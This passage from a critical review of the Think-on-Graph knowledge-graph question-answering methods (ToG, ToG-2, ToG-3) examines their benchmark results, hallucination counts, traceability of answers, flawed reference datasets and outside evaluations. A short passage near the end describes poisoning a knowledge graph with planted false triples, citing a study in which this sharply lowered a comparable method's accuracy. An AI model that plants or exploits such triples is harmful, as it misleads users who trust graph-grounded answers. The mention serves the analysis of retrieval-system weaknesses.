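Wu and colleagues define the goal as the smallest subgraph that is sufficient to answer the question, but the procedure stops at the first subgraph the Reflector accepts, without looking for the smallest. They also offer a proof that the process converges on sufficient evidence, but they assume that each revision helps on average, which is the main thing in doubt, and they allow unlimited rounds. In practice they suggest three rounds, and 48% of their questions used three, so some of those searches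 may have run out of rounds.

### ToG-3 against its rivals

In the comparison in the September 2025 version of the paper, every method used the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and each result was the average of three runs. HippoRAG-2, the strongest competing method, also extracts a graph from documents, but it ranks passages with a variant of PageRank, the algorithm Google first used for web pages.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Musique | Average exact match | Average F1 |
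|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG-3 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.312 |
| HippoRAG-2 | 0.612 | 0.491 | 0.212 | 0.438 | 0.311 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.634 | 0.382 | 0.230 | 0.415 | 0.232 |
| GraphRAG | 0.337 | 0.439 | 0.109 | 0.295 | 0.012 |
| ToG-2 | 0.308 | 0.401 | 0.103 | 0.271 | 0.151 |
| LightRAG | 0.308 | 0.420 | 0.082 | 0.270 | 0.015 |

ToG-3 has the best averages but doesn't have the top score on every dataset, though Wu and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms all competitors". Plain retrieval scored higher on Musique, which they describe as a challenging test of multi-step reasoning, and came within half a point of ToG-3 on HotpotQA. Almost all of ToG-3's lead over plain retrieval comes from 2WikiMultihopQA. HippoRAG-2 had a higher F1 than ToG-3 on HotpotQA, 0.534 to 0.516, and was 0.001 behind on average F1.

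The average F1 scores in this table are also always lower than the exact-match scores, which should be impossible. F1 here gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference, and an exact match gets full marks on both measures. The paper's appendix gives the standard definitions, which don't explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that "exact match" checked whether the reference appeared anywhere in the answer. Wu and colleagues present "ryan adams is american." as a correct answer where the reference is "america", which is consistent with this. It would also explain GraphRAG's scores of 0.295 and 0.012, since a long answer can contain the right words along with hundreds of others. If so, these exact-match scores reward longer answers and are not comparable with those in the earlier papers.

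When Wu and colleagues ran ToG-2 without Freebase or Wikidata, it did much worse than plain retrieval. This is striking because four of ToG-2's authors also worked on ToG-3. The result and the thinned-graph test suggest that much of ToG-2's success depended on a graph that volunteers had spent years curating. For someone who has only documents, searching the text directly looks like a better choice than ToG-2.

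Revising the question seems to be the most useful part of ToG-3. Without it, average exact match fell from 0.453 to 0.396, below plain retrieval. The average was 0.425 without revising the subgraph and 0.448 without community summaries. Model size mattered about as much: a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.408 and a 72-billion one 0.475. Wu and colleagues didn't test the rival methods at those sizes, so they haven't shown that ToG-3's advantage grows as models get smaller, even though they built it for small models. They also didn't rerun the financial questions.

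Community summaries should help more with broad questions, such as which policies would widen access to nutritious food. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers to such questions. It chose ToG-3's answer over plain retrieval's 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the subject, and over GraphRAG's 49% to 52% of the time, which is a tie.

In January 2026, Wu and colleagues revised the paper, adding more experiments and a reranker agent, which re-sorts search results by relevance. In the new abstract, they still claim that ToG-3 outperforms the baselines on both kinds of question.

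### The cost of ToG-3

In the 2025 tests, ToG-3 took an average of 10.1 hours to build a graph from roughly 9,000 passages on a server with eight A100 processors. LightRAG took the same time, and GraphRAG took 13.1 hours. ToG-3 needed 15.0 seconds to answer each question, compared with 8.6 for GraphRAG and 6.3 for LightRAG. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the delay and recommend ToG-3 where accuracy matters more than speed. They give no times for HippoRAG-2 or plain retrieval, the two methods that came closest to ToG-3 in accuracy. Plain retrieval builds no graph, so it avoids most of those ten hours.

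## Whether the method reduces hallucination and makes answers traceable, and how others judged it

Most of the figures so far show how often an answer matched a reference answer. There is less evidence that the method reduces hallucination and makes answers traceable, and only one example supports the claim that it can be used to correct faulty facts.

### Counting hallucinations

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on three datasets into hallucinations, refusals and format errors. They report that on GrailQA, ToG cut hallucinations by 50% and refusals by 60% compared with prompting a model without a graph. But they "generalize incorrect answers as hallucinations", so the category includes any wrong answer that isn't a refusal or a format error. ToG with ChatGPT gave 56% fewer wrong answers of all kinds on GrailQA than chain-of-thought prompting, so the drop in hallucinations mostly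 reflects the gain in accuracy.

Ma and colleagues have better evidence, because they read the answers. They took 50 random HotpotQA questions and classified the responses of ToG-2 and of GPT-3.5 with self-consistency. Hallucination explained 9.7% of ToG-2's wrong answers and 72.7% of GPT-3.5's. They give only percentages, but these fit the following counts, which are an inference:

| Verdict | ToG-2 | GPT-3.5 with self-consistency |
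|---|---|---|
| Right, scored as right | 19 | 15 |
| Wrong, scored as right | 0 | 2 |
| Right, scored as wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 3 | 24 |
| Information missing or not found | 15 | – |
| Misunderstood the question | 1 | 3 |

The two systems were almost level by exact match, at 19 and 17. Readers judged 31 of ToG-2's answers correct and 21 of GPT-3.5's. The gap in hallucinations, 3 against 24, is too wide to be chance even in a sample this small.

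Missing information accounts for 48.3% of ToG-2's wrong answers. GPT-3.5 has no such category because it had no source to search. Ma and colleagues observe that ToG-2 tends to refuse to answer when it finds too little, which is better than hallucinating, but they don't say how many of these 15 cases were refusals. If ToG-2 guessed in all of them, the comparison would be 18 against 24, which is much less impressive.

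The caution also makes ToG-2 get some answers wrong. One statement in Creak is that Quark, a character in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, served a man a drink. ToG-2 found a passage describing Quark as the bartender, but still answered "false" because no passage mentioned the drink. The original ToG inferred that a bartender would have served the drink and answered correctly.

In another case, the reference answer was wrong. Creak labels the claim "Parkinson's disease causes various hallucinations in people" as "false". ToG-2 found text linking the disease to hallucinations, answered "true" and was marked wrong. ToG found no evidence either way, answered "false" for that reason and was marked correct.

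### Where the answers came from

Sun and colleagues also examined the sources of ToG's correct answers on CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA. Roughly 20% came from the model's internal knowledge alone, and about 7% combined internal knowledge with the paths. So for over a quarter of the correct answers, the displayed path leaves out at least part of the basis.

The "Renegade" question is an example of the mixed kind. ToG's best path runs from the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the only other path leads to an unnamed entity. Neither has a triple linking the Steelers to a state, so the model supplies Pennsylvania from memory. Its reply opens with "Based on the given knowledge triples" and gives both the team and the state, without indicating that the state came from memory.

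That is harmless here, because anyone can check where Pittsburgh is. It would matter more in a question about who owns a company, because a link from the model's memory would look as well sourced as the links from the graph.

Sun and colleagues then compared ToG's paths with the reference queries. The relations were identical for about 30% of the correct answers and did not overlap for about 21%. They took the lack of overlap as a sign that ToG finds new routes through the graph. Some of these paths probably are new routes, but others could be irrelevant paths that the model ignored while answering from memory. The 21% is close to the 20% of answers that came from memory alone, which would fit the second explanation, but Sun and colleagues don't report how far the two groups overlap.

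### Whether the path produced the answer

Even when a path contains the answer, it may not have affected the model's response. On WebQSP, ChatGPT without a graph scored about four fifths of what it scored with ToG, so it could have produced up to that share of the correct answers anyway. The path is still useful for checking the answer, but it may not explain why the model gave it. Testing that requires changing the path and seeing whether the answer changes. The ToG-2 paper came closest to this with its thinned-graph test, but it reports only overall accuracy.

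Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, ran an experiment of this kind, though not on ToG. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions based on Wikidata. Each question came with 50 triples, including those needed to answer it. Canedo scored the answers from 0 to 1, then replaced the triples with those from an unrelated question and scored the new answers.

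When the prompt also let the models use their own knowledge, swapping in irrelevant facts lowered the average score from 0.627 to 0.231. Nearly all of the remaining score came from questions the models could already answer unaided. With the irrelevant facts, they scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the others.

ToG's prompts also let the model use its own knowledge, so the paths are probably the best guide to an answer's source where that knowledge is weakest. For example, GPT-3.5 answered none of IDEA's financial questions on its own. For well-known facts, a correct path doesn't show that the model used it to reach the correct answer.

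A stricter prompt would tie answers more closely to the graph. When Canedo told the models to use only the supplied facts, the score with the wrong triples fell to 0.005 because the models declined to answer. With such a prompt, ToG would also lose answers like Pennsylvania, where the graph supplies only part of the information needed. Canedo tried to measure how much the stricter prompt would reduce accuracy when the facts are right, but couldn't, because the two prompts produced differently formatted answers and the scoring was sensitive to the format.

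Another option is to restrict what the model can write. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating graph retrieval, describes a method called Graph-Constrained Reasoning that allows only paths that exist in the graph, so every step corresponds to a stored link. But when the graph has a gap or an error, the method fails without warning, and the user can't tell whether the graph or the model caused the failure.

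One advantage of ToG over systems in which the model lists its own evidence is that ToG's program fetches the triples, so the model can't invent one. In Canedo's tests, about 9% of the triples that models cited did not match any they had been given, even when all the supplied facts were relevant.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) examines AI agents that explore a graph and then cite entities from it. It finds that the cited entities are often necessary for an accurate answer but not sufficient, because the answer can also depend on parts of the graph the agent did not cite.

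Accuracy scores don't measure any of this. In *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), Ahmad and Khan found that removing graph retrieval from a system left its score for matching wording intact but removed all the traceable evidence. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores grounding separately, according to whether an answer is fully supported by the graph, partly supported, or drawn from the model's memory as a fallback. ToG did better than prompting without a graph, but its grounding "stays limited". The paper proposes a rival method, so its researchers have a stake in that result, but the finding fits Sun and colleagues' own figures.

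### Correcting a wrong fact

Sun and colleagues illustrate correction with a question about the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. ToG went from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies, and from the team to Bright House Field, an outdated name for the stadium. Without a graph, the model had given the newer name, "Spectrum Field".

The proposed remedy is for a user who doubts the answer to trace the path back, find the outdated triple and correct it. This is easier than changing a model's memory. But the graph caused the error, by leading the model away from a better answer it already had.

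The user also has to know the right answer. New Bing gave a third answer, BayCare Ballpark, which had been the stadium's name since 2021. Sun and colleagues' correction was therefore also out of date in 2023.

A less obvious fault is that the path's last relation, "arena stadium", isn't specific to spring training. It could just as well lead to the ground in Philadelphia where the Phillies play their home games. Sun and colleagues present the path as new and shorter than the reference query, which uses a relation for training grounds, but it is shorter partly because it skips the step that would justify the answer.

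This is one case, and Sun and colleagues don't measure how often users find such faults or how much their corrections help. Users would also need a way to decide which answers to check. According to *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model's stated confidence is a poor guide, because systems using knowledge graphs are often severely overconfident, even when the retrieved facts are incomplete or unreliable. To correct this, Ren and colleagues have the model answer again, assuming its paths were poor, and then once more, assuming it misused them. An answer that the model keeps in both rounds gets a higher score.

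The graph is easy to correct, but that also makes it easy to tamper with. Canedo points out that someone with access to the graph could plant false triples without putting any suspicious text in the prompt. Canedo didn't test an attack, but cites Zhao and colleagues, who used planted triples to cut the score of RoG, a comparable method, from 70% to 38%.

### Reference answers that share the graph's errors

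In the stadium case, Bright House Field was also the reference answer, so ToG's outdated reply counted as correct and the model's newer one as wrong. The reference answer came from Freebase, the graph ToG was searching. Freebase shut down in 2016, so both the graph and the reference answers drawn from it will be out of date on facts that have changed since then.

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 such datasets and judged an average of 57% to be correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP (100 questions checked), 49% for CWQ (300) and 30% for GrailQA (60). Some answers were outdated or incomplete, and others made no sense, such as WebQSP's answer of "2005" to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

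GPT-4 with ToG matched the reference answer on 82.6% of WebQSP questions. If only 52% of the questions are sound, as Zhang and colleagues found in a sample of 100, ToG must have matched the reference on flawed questions that make up at least about 31% of the set. Not all of those answers need be false, because the audit also marked down vague questions and incomplete answer lists, and a sample that small leaves a margin of about ten points either way. But a method that reads the same graph as the question writers will tend to repeat their errors and be marked correct, while a better-informed model will tend to be marked wrong.

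The audit also slightly weakens Ren and colleagues' finding. One of their tests used MetaQA, a set of film questions, and only 20% of the MetaQA questions in the audit were correct. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence may come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of faulty reference answers.

### Tests by other researchers

Since ICLR accepted the first two papers, the response has come from researchers who work on question answering and retrieval. Many of them use ToG as a baseline for their own methods, so they have a reason to want it to perform worse than those methods.

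Zhang and colleagues probably ran the fairest outside test, because they were promoting a dataset rather than a rival method, although they did want the dataset to look difficult. To build the dataset, KGQAGen-10k, they had GPT-4.1 expand a small piece of Wikidata until it could support a question of at least two hops. They then ran a database query to check that the graph gave the stated answer. They reviewed 300 of the questions by hand and found that 96% were correct.

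They ran ToG and several alternatives on 1,079 test questions. The last column below also accepts answers that a second model judged to mean the same as the reference:

| Setup | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o with Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 49.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o with ToG | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o with Plan-on-Graph | 50.7 | 60.2 |
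| Llama-2-7B, given the right facts | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o, given the right facts | 82.5 | 84.9 |

ToG added four to six points, about twice the gain from switching to GPT-4.1, which needs no graph and no extra calls. In 2023, it had added 20 points for ChatGPT on CWQ. Llama-2-7B scored only 12.3% on its own by the looser measure, but when given the right facts, it easily beat the combination of GPT-4o and ToG, which is more surprising. The answers were all in Wikidata, so ToG scored low because its search failed to find facts that were there, not because the graph had gaps.

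*TRIAGE* suggests why this can happen in graph searches generally. If the right path is longer than the hop limit, or if the beam prunes it, the search can't reach the answer even though the graph contains it. In *Plan-on-Graph*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2024) similarly object that earlier methods fix the breadth of the search in advance and can't go back to correct mistakes. Their method adapts the breadth and corrects itself, but it beat ToG by at most a point on KGQAGen-10k, or about three to eleven questions, so self-correction alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

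Canedo's results point to the simpler change of pruning less. Filling about half of the prompt with irrelevant triples changed the average score by only 0.003, as long as the prompt still contained the answer path. If that holds for ToG, narrowing the search to three paths adds little accuracy and risks losing the right one. However, Canedo's prompts never held more than 200 triples, and a well-connected entity in Wikidata can have far more.

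Canedo also found that models scored 0.057 lower when shown the correct facts one hop at a time than when shown them all at once. This is only a slight reason to doubt ToG's design, because the experiment fixed the steps in advance, whereas ToG lets the model choose them.

The code has attracted moderate interest. Sun first released it from a personal GitHub account, then moved it to the IDEA-FinAI account. By April 2026 it was listed under DataArcTech, apparently the company linked to the third paper, and had 627 stars, according to SourcePulse's *ToG by DataArcTech*. Stars work like bookmarks, so they don't show how many people run the code.
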